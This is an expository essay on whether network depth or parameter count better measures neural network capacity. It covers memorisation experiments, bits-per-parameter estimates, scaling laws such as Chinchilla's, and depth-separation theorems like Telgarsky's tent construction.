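# Depth and parameter count as measures of neural network capacity, and how each affects generalisation

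## What capacity, depth and parameter count mean

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The function depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Adding layers or widening existing ones makes a network bigger and usually adds parameters. Depth (the number of layers) and parameter count are the two common measures of a network's size. Researchers use both as stand-ins for capacity, which is roughly how much a network can fit, but they disagree about which is the better stand-in and whether either predicts how well the network will do on new data.

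### Units, layers and loss

The smallest working part of a network is the unit. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and one extra number (the bias), and passes the sum through a non-linear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a non-linear function, adding layers would not let a network compute anything new, because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer.

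Units that receive the same inputs form a layer, and each layer feeds the next. The layers between the input and the output layer are called hidden layers. In a fully connected network, every unit receives every output of the layer before it. Width, W, is the number of units in a layer. Depth, L, is the number of layers a signal passes through, including the output layer. Some authors count only hidden layers, so the same network can have depth 1 in one paper and depth 2 in another. The parameter count, P, is the number of weights and biases.

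Training starts from random parameters. The network makes predictions on a batch of examples, a loss function measures how wrong they are, and an optimiser adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. The average loss over the training examples is the training loss, and the average over examples held back from training is the test loss. Generalisation means performance on the held-back examples, and the generalisation gap is the difference between training and test performance.

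A small generalisation gap does not guarantee a low test error. A network with 10% training error and 11% test error has a gap of only one percentage point, yet it does worse on new data than a network with no training error and 6% test error.

### Two kinds of capacity

A network has a fixed structure and a great many possible settings of its parameters. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, use "representational capacity" for the set of functions that the network could compute under some setting. Training may never reach most of those functions. They therefore define effective capacity for a whole learning algorithm, meaning the network plus its training recipe (optimiser, learning rate, number of passes through the data, and so on). It is the set of functions that the algorithm would arrive at on some dataset or other:

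EC(A) = {h : there is a dataset D for which h is in A(D)}

Here A is the learning algorithm and A(D) is the set of functions it can produce from D. A(D) is a set because training involves randomness. Changing the learning rate can change the effective capacity but not the representational capacity.

Sets of functions are hard to compare, so most work measures capacity as a number of examples. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, define it as the number of training examples needed to guarantee that test error stays close to training error. They add that this is roughly the largest number of randomly labelled examples that the networks can fit. VC dimension measures representational capacity as the largest number of points to which a class of functions can give every possible yes-or-no labelling. Effective model complexity measures effective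 capacity as the largest training set that a given network and training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, note that people use "capacity", "flexibility", "expressiveness" and "complexity" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes not. This causes a good deal of apparent disagreement, because "capacity" can refer both to what a theorem shows a deep network could compute and to what an experiment shows it did fit.

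A network with enough capacity to memorise its training set can still generalise well. The standard test of this uses random labels. Following a 2017 experiment by Zhang and others, Arpit and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels they had shuffled or replaced at random. The networks can fit such data without much extra training time, but what they learn is useless on new images, since random labels contain nothing to generalise. The same architectures do well on new images after training on the real labels, so a network's ability to fit noise does not determine how it will perform on data that has structure. When Arpit and colleagues mixed noise examples into MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they found that the best validation score needed a larger network, although traditional theory implies that a smaller one would do better.

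The same thing happens with much simpler models than neural networks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, fits a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power and penalises higher powers more heavily. The fit relies on the low powers and is smooth when the data are simple, but the same model passes through every point when the data are pure noise.

Once a network fits its training data, its size can be only weakly linked to how well it generalises. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports results for five fully connected networks with hidden widths from 64 to 1,024 and parameter counts from 6.0 million to 14.2 million. All five reached a training error of 0.0002 or less, and the gap between test and training error stayed between 0.0186 and 0.0215, with no steady trend as width increased.

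### Counting parameters by hand

In *Do Larger Fully Connected Neural Networks Generalize Better?*, Jalili Torkamani, Hamid and Ishag (2026) trained two small image classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Each picture has 28 × 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers. A unit connected to all 784 inputs has 784 weights and one bias, which makes 785 parameters. A fully connected layer has (number of inputs + 1) × (number of units) parameters, and P is the sum over all layers.

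The smaller network has one hidden layer of 120 units:

- hidden layer: 785 × 120 = 94,200
- output layer: 121 × 10 = 1,210
- total: 95,410

The larger has hidden layers of 500, 300 and 60 units:

- first hidden layer: 785 × 500 = 392,500
- second hidden layer: 501 × 300 = 150,300
- third hidden layer: 301 × 60 = 18,060
- output layer: 61 × 10 = 610
- total: 561,470

Jalili Torkamani and colleagues trained each network under four recipes, combining two learning rates with two settings of a penalty on large weights. For each network they kept the run with the lowest loss on a separate validation set. The larger network classified 88.77% of the test pictures correctly and the smaller one 88.52%, a difference of 25 pictures in 10,000. Both had a test loss of 0.3300. When the two networks were trained with the same recipe, the larger one did better in only one of the four comparisons. Each network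 was trained only once per recipe, and changing the recipe alone moved the smaller network's accuracy by 0.84 percentage points, more than three times the difference between the two selected runs.

Even a large and repeatable difference would have been hard to interpret, because L went from 2 to 4 between the two networks, the width of the first hidden layer went from 120 to 500, and P rose by a factor of 5.9. Jalili Torkamani and colleagues say they cannot isolate any one of these factors, and they recommend that future experiments use networks of matched capacity.

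Such a match is easy to find. A single hidden layer of h units on this task has 785h + 10(h + 1) = 795h + 10 parameters. Setting h to 706 gives 561,280, only 190 fewer than the larger network. A deeper network can also match the smaller one, since three hidden layers of 96 units each have 94,954 parameters, 456 fewer than the smaller network.

| Hidden layers | L | P |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2 | 95,410 |
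| 96, 96, 96 | 4 | 94,954 |
| 706 | 2 | 561,280 |
| 500, 300, 60 | 4 | 561,470 |

Training all four, several times each, would let an experimenter compare depths at the same P and parameter counts at the same depth. Width would still differ in every pair, because with ordinary layers any two of L, W and P determine the third.

The same bookkeeping works for the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It consists of a stack of near-identical blocks, so L is the number of blocks, and W is the length of the vector that each token (a word or piece of a word) carries from block to block. Every block has an attention part, which lets tokens draw on one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token by itself. Attention uses four W × W matrices, or 4W² parameters. The feed-forward part typically expands the vector to 4W numbers and shrinks it back, which takes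 another 8W². The total of 12W² per block is the figure that *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) uses. Outside the blocks, one matrix turns tokens into vectors and another turns vectors back into scores for tokens, and each has W parameters for every entry in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of V tokens,

P ≈ 12LW² + 2WV

Many recent models add a third matrix to the feed-forward part to act as a gate. If the expanded size stays at 4W, the block then has 16W² parameters. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, gives an example with 64 gated blocks, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000. This model has about 17.4 billion parameters (the guide rounds the width down and gets 16 billion), and the vocabulary matrices hold only 1.5% of them.

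Doubling the depth of such a model roughly doubles P, while doubling the width roughly quadruples it. This L × W² scaling is much less accurate for the clothing classifiers, where the first hidden layer holds 70% of the larger network's parameters because the input is wide.

### Three ways to separate the factors

The simplest way to test the effect of depth is to add layers and keep the width fixed, as Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues do for some of their networks. But this also raises the parameter count P. In a transformer, for example, every new layer adds its own attention and feed-forward weights (*DeepLoop*, 2026). If the deeper network performs better, the extra parameters may be the reason. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) calls this the confound between depth and size. It is a serious problem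 for language models, whose performance on a wide range of tasks is known to improve with size.

Their remedy is the fixed-budget comparison, which adds layers and narrows them to keep P constant. Petty and colleagues built three families of transformers this way, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. They left W and the attention part untouched and took all the savings from the feed-forward part. If a model with L₀ blocks and a feed-forward size of F₀ gains k blocks, each block's feed-forward size has to fall by

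(1 − L₀ / (L₀ + k)) × (F₀ + 2W)

For the conventional F₀ = 4W, doubling the number of blocks means cutting the feed-forward size by 3W, to W. If it shrinks further, the feed-forward part has to compress each token's vector into fewer numbers than it started with. Petty and colleagues found that performance begins to worsen at about that point. Other experimenters narrow the whole model instead. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) varies depth from 16 to 64 layers at 374 million parameters and again at 778 million. By the formula above, four times the depth means roughly half the width.

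The fixed-budget design holds the parameter count P constant but lets width vary with depth. A deep network may therefore do worse because it is too narrow, and the result can depend on how much width the experimenter traded for depth. Very deep networks can also need a different training recipe from shallow ones, and matching parameter counts does not remove that difference.

Reusing layers breaks the link between L and P altogether. Eigen, Rolfe and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding Deep Architectures using a Recursive Convolutional Network*, did this with convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. The number of filters in a layer (they count the resulting "feature maps") plays the part of width. They made all layers after the first the same size, then built versions in which those layers share one set of weights, so that the signal passes through the same layer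 again and again. This allows three comparisons that ordinary layers rule out:

- more passes through the shared layer, with width and P constant
- shared against separate weights, with width and depth constant, so that only P changes
- a wide network with shared weights against a narrow one with separate weights, with depth and P constant

The last comparison matches P very closely. With three layers after the first, a network with 71 feature maps and separate weights has 195,473 parameters, and one with 108 feature maps and shared weights has 195,058.

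The current descendants of this idea are looped transformers, which run a block of layers several times. Their executed depth (layers run) therefore exceeds the number of layers stored, and they have fewer unique parameters (those stored) than an ordinary network of the same executed depth. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, models that run their shared layers two, four and eight times store about 61%, 41% and 31% as many parameters, respectively, as an unlooped model of the same width.

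Comparing looped and ordinary transformers with the same parameter count P does not control for compute per stored parameter. Training an ordinary transformer takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, and running the whole stack r times multiplies that by about r. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) stresses that every extra loop must still be executed. A looped model that beats an ordinary one with the same P has therefore also used more compute, and the ordinary model might have caught up if the same compute had gone into more layers or more data. Sharing weights also forces each pass to apply the same transformation, so a looped layer is not a perfect substitute for a new one.

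There are four main positions on what measures capacity. Some researchers count parameters, on the idea that each one lets a network fit roughly one more example. Others count layers, because deep networks can compute some functions with far fewer units than shallow networks need. A third position combines the two. Theorems on VC dimension support it, since the bound for ReLU networks grows roughly as depth times parameter count. Critics of all size measures, including Wilson, hold that parameter counting is "a poor proxy for model complexity" and look instead at which of the many possible solutions a network tends to find.

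## The case for counting parameters

Researchers who measure capacity by parameter count reason that a network stores everything it learns in its parameters, so the number of parameters limits how much it can learn. On this view, it matters little whether those parameters form many narrow layers or a few wide ones. The idea is older than deep learning, and its clearest example is a network with no hidden layers.

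### One coefficient for each label

Linear regression predicts a label as a weighted sum of d input numbers, and its only parameters are the d weights. If d training points form the rows of a matrix X, and no row is a linear combination of the others, then X has an inverse and the weights w = X⁻¹y fit any labels y exactly. The row for an additional point must be a linear combination of those d rows, so the weights already determine its prediction, and the model can't also fit an arbitrary label for that point.

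A straight line has two coefficients, a slope and an intercept. It can fit any label at x = 1 and any label at x = 3. If those labels are 5 and 1, the line must give 3 at x = 2, so it cannot also fit a label of 4 there.

In this setting the number of coefficients also controls generalisation. If the true relation is linear and the labels have random noise of variance σ², least squares with d coefficients and n ≥ d points has an expected squared error of σ²(1 − d/n) on the training labels and σ²(1 + d/n) on fresh labels for the same points. The generalisation gap is therefore 2σ²d/n. With 1,000 points, 10 coefficients give a gap of 2% of the noise variance, and 500 coefficients give a gap equal to the noise variance.

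### Networks of threshold units

Much of the early theory of neural networks dealt with hard-threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) recounts that the VC dimension of networks of such units equals the number of weights up to logarithmic factors, regardless of depth.

A counting argument shows why the VC dimension cannot be much larger than P. Take n fixed inputs. A threshold unit with k parameters can split them into ones and zeros in at most (en/k)^k ways, where e is about 2.718. Now go through the network unit by unit, starting from the input. Once the earlier units have settled on their outputs, the next unit again faces n fixed points, so it multiplies the number of possible outcomes by at most its own factor. The exponents add up to P, and the whole network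 can produce at most (en)^P labellings. Fitting every possible labelling of n points takes 2ⁿ of them, so

2ⁿ ≤ (en)^P, or n ≤ P log₂(en)

For P = 1,000 this fails once n passes about 15,350. It makes no difference which layer a parameter belongs to.

The argument depends on units that output only 0 or 1. A ReLU outputs a continuous value, so the next layer can face infinitely many arrangements of its inputs, and the multiplication no longer works. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro note that with such activations the VC dimension can grow with the square of the number of weights. But the constructions that achieve this use weights of very high precision and vastly different magnitudes. A defender of parameter counting can reply that real networks store their weights in 16 or 32 bits and learn them through training, so this extra capacity may never be available in practice.

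### Bits per parameter

Limited precision leads to the storage argument. If a computer stores each parameter in b bits, a network with P parameters has at most 2^(bP) distinct settings. Suppose the training data contain B bits of arbitrary information, such as people's birthdays, that cannot be worked out from anything else. Different sets of birthdays need different settings, so the network can store them all only if B is at most bP. This limit also does not depend on depth. It is loose because it assumes that training can use every bit. Experiments measure how many bits per parameter training actually fills, and whether that number stays the same as networks grow.

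Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies to measure how much knowledge transformers store. Each person had a gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and working city. The values were random, except that the employer determined the working city. They contain about 47.6 bits of information per person, plus a few bits for the name. Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-type transformers with 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters on English sentences stating these facts, with each fact appearing 1,000 times in varied wording. They then computed how many bits a model must hold to predict the facts as well as it did.

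In one experiment, the facts about ten million people amount to about 516 million bits, including 4 bits for each name. A model with 20 blocks and a width of 1,024 has about 255 million parameters on this data, so it would need to store about 2 bits per parameter to learn everything. This was roughly the limit. Models that needed no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned nearly all the facts, the best models stored at least 2, and none stored more than 2.3. After further training on questions about half of the people, the models could also answer questions about the other half, with some loss of accuracy for models right at the limit.

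Several changes to the architecture barely affected this figure. Removing the feed-forward part of every block did not lower it. In a mixture-of-experts model that used only 8.8% of its parameters for any one token, capacity per stored parameter fell by a factor of only 1.3. The training data had a much larger effect. With 100 appearances of each fact instead of 1,000, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the text described other people who each appeared only rarely, capacity for the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20. So 2 bits per parameter measures effective capacity when the training data is favourable.

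Allen-Zhu and Li say their result holds "irrespective of depth or width", but they did not compare depths at a fixed parameter count. Their models include shallow, wide ones (2 blocks, width 1,280) and deep, narrow ones (16 blocks, width 256), and they deliberately left out models of similar size. Their evidence is that all the shapes fell in the same band, from 1.8 to 2.3, which is wide enough to allow a depth effect of up to about a quarter. Models with a single block did store slightly less.

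In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random tokens, which left nothing to generalise. They drew each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carries 11 bits and a 64-token sequence carries 704. They measured memorisation as the total number of bits in the dataset minus the number the trained model still needed to encode it. This amount rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity.

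Their models had 1 to 8 blocks and stored about 3.5 bits per parameter on average in 16-bit precision. The largest in their published grid, with 6.86 million parameters, held about 25 million bits, or about 35,700 random sequences. Training in 32-bit precision raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the extra bits in each parameter went unused. In 32-bit precision, capacity rose 80-fold across the grid as parameter count rose 85-fold.

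Morris and colleagues did not match parameter counts either, but their grid crosses depth with width, and some of its entries come close. These are the 16-bit results for four such pairs:

| Shallower network | P | Bits per parameter | Deeper network | P | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1, W = 64 | 185,000 | 3.74 | L = 8, W = 32 | 169,000 | 2.86 |
| L = 1, W = 128 | 469,000 | 3.61 | L = 8, W = 64 | 535,000 | 3.19 |
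| L = 1, W = 256 | 1,330,000 | 2.88 | L = 4, W = 128 | 1,060,000 | 3.53 |
| L = 2, W = 256 | 2,120,000 | 3.66 | L = 8, W = 128 | 1,860,000 | 3.49 |

The shallower network stored more per parameter in three pairs and less in one, with differences between 5% and 31%. The result for the second pair reverses in 32-bit precision. The networks in the first pair also distribute their parameters differently, with about 71% in the vocabulary matrix in the shallow network and 39% in the deep one. Depth therefore has some effect at this scale, but the effect has no consistent direction and is far smaller than the 80-fold effect of size.

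The number of bits stored per parameter varies between set-ups. Morris and colleagues cite theory going back to the 1960s that gives single-layer networks up to 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the random-data test on six model widths and again finds that capacity grows almost linearly with P, but at only 0.78 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the figure from Morris and colleagues. Parameter count therefore predicts relative capacity within one family of models and one training recipe, but predicting how much a network will store also requires a measurement from that family. The storage argument also implies that running the same layers repeatedly does not let a network store more facts, and experiments on looped networks test this.

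Storage capacity also affects generalisation. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, test loss rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model with no room left for individual examples has to store what the examples have in common.

### The scaling-law formula

Practitioners have also used parameter counts to plan the training of large language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that with plenty of data a transformer's test loss falls in proportion to P^(−0.076), where P is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5%.

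Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that handles size and data together:

loss = E + A/P^a + B/n^b

- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Text is partly unpredictable, so this part would remain with unlimited parameters and data.
- A/P^a is the shortfall from having only P parameters, even with perfect training.
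- B/n^b is the shortfall from training on only n tokens, for a limited number of steps.

Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. They used the analysis to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For that model the formula gives

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

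Gopher, an earlier model from the same company, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its size term is smaller, at 0.052, but its data term is 0.251, so the total is 1.99. The two models took similar compute to train, because P × n is similar for both. The formula predicts a lower loss for the smaller model with more data, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

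This formula does not include depth or width. A transformer with 12 blocks of width 22,000 and one with 192 blocks of width 5,500 both have about 69.7 billion parameters outside the vocabulary matrices, so the formula gives both a loss of 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues justify the size term by treating all transformers with P parameters as a single set of functions. This assumes that parameter count alone is enough to measure capacity, which is the claim that needs to be proved.

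The formula is still a standard tool, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that it predicts poorly when fitted to small runs and extrapolated to much larger ones, and that the errors grow with the difference in compute.

### Shape at equal parameter count

The best-known direct evidence for this view comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who varied the number of blocks L and adjusted the width W to keep the parameter count, about 12LW², constant. Their billion-parameter models ranged from 6 blocks of width 4,288 to 207 blocks of width 768. The 6-block model reached a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 blocks of width 1,600, the shape of the largest GPT-2. They concluded that performance depends "very weakly" on depth versus width "within reasonable limits", since changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect.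 Models with fewer than two blocks, or with extreme ratios, did not follow this trend.

The exact claim Kaplan and colleagues make depends on leaving the vocabulary and position matrices out of the parameter count. When they included these matrices, performance appeared to depend strongly on the number of layers as well. This is because two models with the same total can have very different numbers of parameters in their blocks. One of the smallest models, with 2 blocks, a width of 128 and a vocabulary of 50,257, has about 0.4 million parameters in its blocks and 6.4 million in its vocabulary matrix.

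A 3% difference in loss is also bigger than it sounds. Loss falls so slowly with size that, under Kaplan and colleagues' power law, lowering it by 3% takes about 1.5 times as many parameters. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the law predicts a loss of about 2.3, and 3% of that is 0.07, more than three times the 0.02 they estimate for variation between random seeds. The result shows that shape matters much less than a tenfold change in size, but shape may still matter to someone with a fixed budget.

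Kaplan and colleagues compared models of about 1.5 billion parameters and saw no effect of depth on generalisation to other kinds of text beyond its effect on the ordinary test loss. They suggest that deep transformers might act like collections of shallower ones, which would make depth and width interchangeable. Their 2020 experiments set the learning rate by parameter count alone, although they thought the best value might also depend on width. In later sweeps, such as those in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026), the best depth rises with the parameter budget.

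### Predictions and the main weakness

The parameter-counting view makes fairly definite predictions:

- Adding layers at constant width should help about as much as adding the same number of parameters by widening.
- In a fixed-budget comparison, both the amount a network can fit and its test loss should barely change with shape, except at the extremes.
- If layers share weights, capacity should fall with the number of parameters removed, and extra passes through a shared layer should not restore it.
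- The largest set of random labels a network can fit should grow in proportion to P, at the same rate for deep and shallow networks.

The effect of parameter count on generalisation is less settled, because classical theory and the scaling laws point in opposite directions. Extra coefficients widen the generalisation gap in linear regression, whereas extra parameters always lower the test loss in the scaling-law formula. Part of the difference comes from the amount of data. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, with most of the text used about once, so it had little chance to overfit. Neither result covers networks with far more parameters than examples, such as many image classifiers.

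The main weakness of the scaling-law evidence is that most model families grow in width and depth together. The models that Hoffmann and colleagues list run from 44 million to 16.2 billion parameters. Over that range the number of blocks rises from 8 to 49 and the width from 512 to 5,120, while the ratio of width to depth stays between 40 and 109. They studied model size and training length, and took the shape of the models from earlier work and experience. A plot of loss against depth for such a family would look almost as smooth as one against parameter count, so a good fit to parameter count cannot show that it is the cause.

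*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) fits separate terms for width, depth and data to the same measurements, so a single size term may combine two effects. Suppose one part of the loss shrinks as 1/W and another as 1/L. For any fixed P, which is proportional to LW², the loss is lowest at the same ratio of width to depth. At that ratio P grows as the cube of the width, so both parts of the loss shrink as P^(−1/3). Models built with the best shape at each size would therefore follow a single power law in P with an exponent of about 0.33, close to the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues found. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) derives the one-third law from separate width and depth laws and finds that it agrees well with the Chinchilla data and with the independently trained Farseer models.

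Those who count parameters can reply that language models in practice don't have extreme depths, such as 2 or 2,000 blocks, and that among sensible shapes the parameter count is enough to plan with. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, parameter count alone accounts for almost 99% of the variation in loss among the best-shaped models. The same pattern appears in transformers that predict the spectra of stars. *Scaling Laws for Emulation of Stellar Spectra* (2025) reports that 167 stable models with at least four layers fall along a narrow band when plotted against parameter count, and that the ratio of depth to width matters less.

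I find this reply convincing as a defence of the planning tool, but much weaker as a claim about what gives a network its capacity. It works only after someone has compared depths and ruled out those that perform badly. In the stellar experiments, models with fewer than four layers did significantly worse than deeper models with similar parameter counts.

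## The case for counting layers

Each layer of a deep network applies functions to the output of the layer before, while widening a layer only adds up more functions of the same input. Applying one function to another can multiply the complexity of the result. If useful functions have this nested form, a network with too few layers may need an enormous number of parameters to represent them.

### Adding pieces and multiplying them

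The graph of a ReLU unit with a single input x has one kink, at the threshold where the unit switches on. A network with one hidden layer of h units outputs a weighted sum of h such graphs, so its own graph has at most h kinks and h + 1 straight pieces. Doubling the width only about doubles the maximum number of pieces.

Suppose g has 4 straight pieces and f has 3. Their sum has at most 6 pieces, because its kinks can only come from the 3 in g and the 2 in f. The composition f(g(x)) can have 12, because the output of g can cross both of f's kinks along each piece of g, splitting that piece into 3. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, uses this multiplication rule to show that a network with l layers of m ReLU units has at most (2m)^l pieces. This bound grows polynomially with width but exponentially with depth.

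### The tent function

Telgarsky's example reaches this kind of growth with two units per layer. On inputs between 0 and 1, define

g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2)

Up to x = 1/2 only the first unit is active, and g rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2. Beyond 1/2 the second unit contributes a slope of −4, and g falls back to 0 with slope −2. The graph is a tent with two pieces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the module is reusable because its output also lies between 0 and 1, so the output of one tent is a valid input to the next.

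Feeding the output of g into a second copy of g produces two tents, or four pieces. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, the first copy's output rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy produces a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, the first copy's output falls back to 0, and the second copy produces the tent again in reverse. The inputs 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 all map to 0.8, so any later layer treats them identically. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so k copies give 2^k.

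With k = 20 there are 1,048,576 pieces from 40 hidden units. A network with one hidden layer gets at most one kink from each unit, so it needs at least 1,048,575 units to compute the same function. Intermediate shapes are possible too. A layer of 32 units can compute five tents' worth of folding in one go, and four such layers compute exactly the same function as the 20 narrow ones:

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Total units | P |
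|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 1,048,575 | at least 1,048,575 | at least 3,145,726 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 1,052,673 |
| 4 | 32 | 128 | 3,265 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 193 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 121 |

Going from one hidden layer to four cuts P by a factor of almost a thousand, and going from four to 20 cuts it by a further factor of 27. So even in the example most favourable to depth, the first few extra layers bring most of the reduction.

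Telgarsky turns this into a classification problem with 2^k evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. The deep network classifies every point correctly. When k = 20, a network with two layers of at most 100 units gets at least 28% of them wrong because it has too few pieces to follow the labels. Since the tents are identical, a looped network can store one three-unit tent and run it k times. The number of pieces then grows with executed depth, while the number of unique parameters stays fixed.

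But the 20-layer network cannot set its million pieces independently. It has 121 parameters, or 3,872 bits at 32 bits each, so it cannot produce arbitrary labels for a million points. It can fit these labels only because they follow a very regular pattern. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) proves a related limit. When the number of randomly labelled points exceeds PL², up to a logarithmic factor, a network with P parameters and L layers will almost always get at least a quarter of them wrong.

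The 2016 paper also contains the best-known general theorem. For every k there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units whose output differs on average by at least 1/64 from that of any network with at most k layers and 2^k units. Such results are called depth separations. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) compares this one to older theorems about logic circuits, in which shallow circuits need exponentially more gates to compute the same functions as deeper ones.

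The theorem's numbers are too far from ordinary practice to have much bearing on whether a transformer should have 24 blocks or 48. At k = 20, it compares a network of 16,008 layers with networks of up to 20 layers and about a million units. Below k = 13, the shallow networks it rules out have fewer units than the deep one, so it does not show that depth reduces the number of units needed.

### Three layers against two

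The tent construction has a single input and an extremely steep graph. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found a separation that depends on the number of inputs, d, and needs only one extra layer. Their function is approximately radial, so its value depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin.

A three-layer network can easily approximate a rapidly varying radial function, which depends only on the input's distance from the origin. The first hidden layer approximates the square of each input, the sum of these squares gives the squared distance, and the second hidden layer applies a one-dimensional function to that number. A two-layer network has no intermediate layer in which to compute the distance. Each of its hidden units varies along only one direction and is constant in every perpendicular direction. The radial function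 varies equally in all directions, and the number of units needed to cover them grows exponentially with the input dimension.

If the input dimension d is large enough, a three-layer network of width proportional to d^(19/4) can express a function that every two-layer network of width up to c·e^(cd) approximates with a mean squared error of at least c, for some fixed constant c. The theorem holds for ReLU, sigmoid and threshold units and puts no limit on the size of the two-layer network's weights, but it assumes a specially chosen distribution of inputs. The three-layer network's width is also large in practice, since d^(19/4) is already about 3 billion for d = 100.

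A follow-up, *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2019), shows that two-layer networks whose width is polynomial in d can approximate any radial function to a fixed accuracy if its slope never exceeds 1. The theorem's hard function must therefore be steeper than that, and its difficulty comes from both its fast oscillation and its radial form.

Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for ten layers against eleven, for example. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks*, mention earlier work showing that proving a separation between two fixed depths greater than 4 runs into known barriers in complexity theory.

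### Replacing width with depth

Vardi and colleagues asked whether, conversely, some wide, shallow networks are equally hard for narrow ones to imitate, and found that they are not. They showed that a network of width max(5d, 10) can approximate any ReLU network of width W and depth L to any accuracy on all but a small fraction of inputs, provided that the original network has d ≤ W inputs and bounded weights, and that the inputs come from a bounded region and their distribution has no extreme concentrations. The narrow network has about W²L² parameters, up to logarithmic factors, compared with about W²L for the original, so removing the width multiplies the parameter count by roughly L. The separation results show that removing depth can increase it exponentially.

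Their construction packs the outputs of an entire layer into the binary digits of one number. The narrow network then uses Telgarsky's tent function to extract a few digits at a time, multiplies them by the right weight and adds the result to a running total, so it simulates the wide layer one connection at a time. The same technique lets deep networks memorise a dataset with far fewer parameters than examples.

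This is a strong result about representational capacity, but it does not give a practical way to build networks. If the original has three layers of width 1,000 and 10 inputs, the replacement is 50 units wide and has on the order of 9 million layers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It also needs high numerical precision, and some of its weights are very large. Keeping the weights bounded increases the parameter count by roughly another factor of WL. Networks narrower than d cannot approximate every function, however deep they are. The theorem also gives the narrow network more parameters than the wide one, so it does not imply that the deeper of two networks with equal P can represent more.

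### How many pieces ordinary networks have

The most serious objection to this line of argument is that it concerns the best possible parameter settings, and real networks are far from them. With several inputs, the straight pieces become linear regions, which are areas of the input space where the network computes a single linear function. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) summarises theoretical results showing that the maximum number of regions typically grows polynomially with width and exponentially with the number of layers. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014), an early paper on that maximum, left open how much of the parameter space produces a given number of regions.

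In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) showed that, for random parameters of the kind that training starts from, the average number of linear regions along any line through the input space is proportional to the number of units. Depth affects this average only by changing the number of units. A network with three hidden layers of 32 units can have up to 33³ = 35,937 regions along a line, but with such random parameters it typically has about 96, roughly the same as a network with one hidden layer of 96 units.

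A unit creates a kink wherever its input crosses its threshold, so it creates many kinks only if its input crosses that threshold many times. An input with a moderate slope can do this only by oscillating over a small range, which a randomly placed threshold will probably miss. So with random weights, each unit adds roughly a constant number of kinks, whichever layer it is in. The tent network escapes this limit because each layer's output fills the range from 0 to 1 and the next layer's threshold is exactly in the middle. Random weights do not line up this way in layer after layer.

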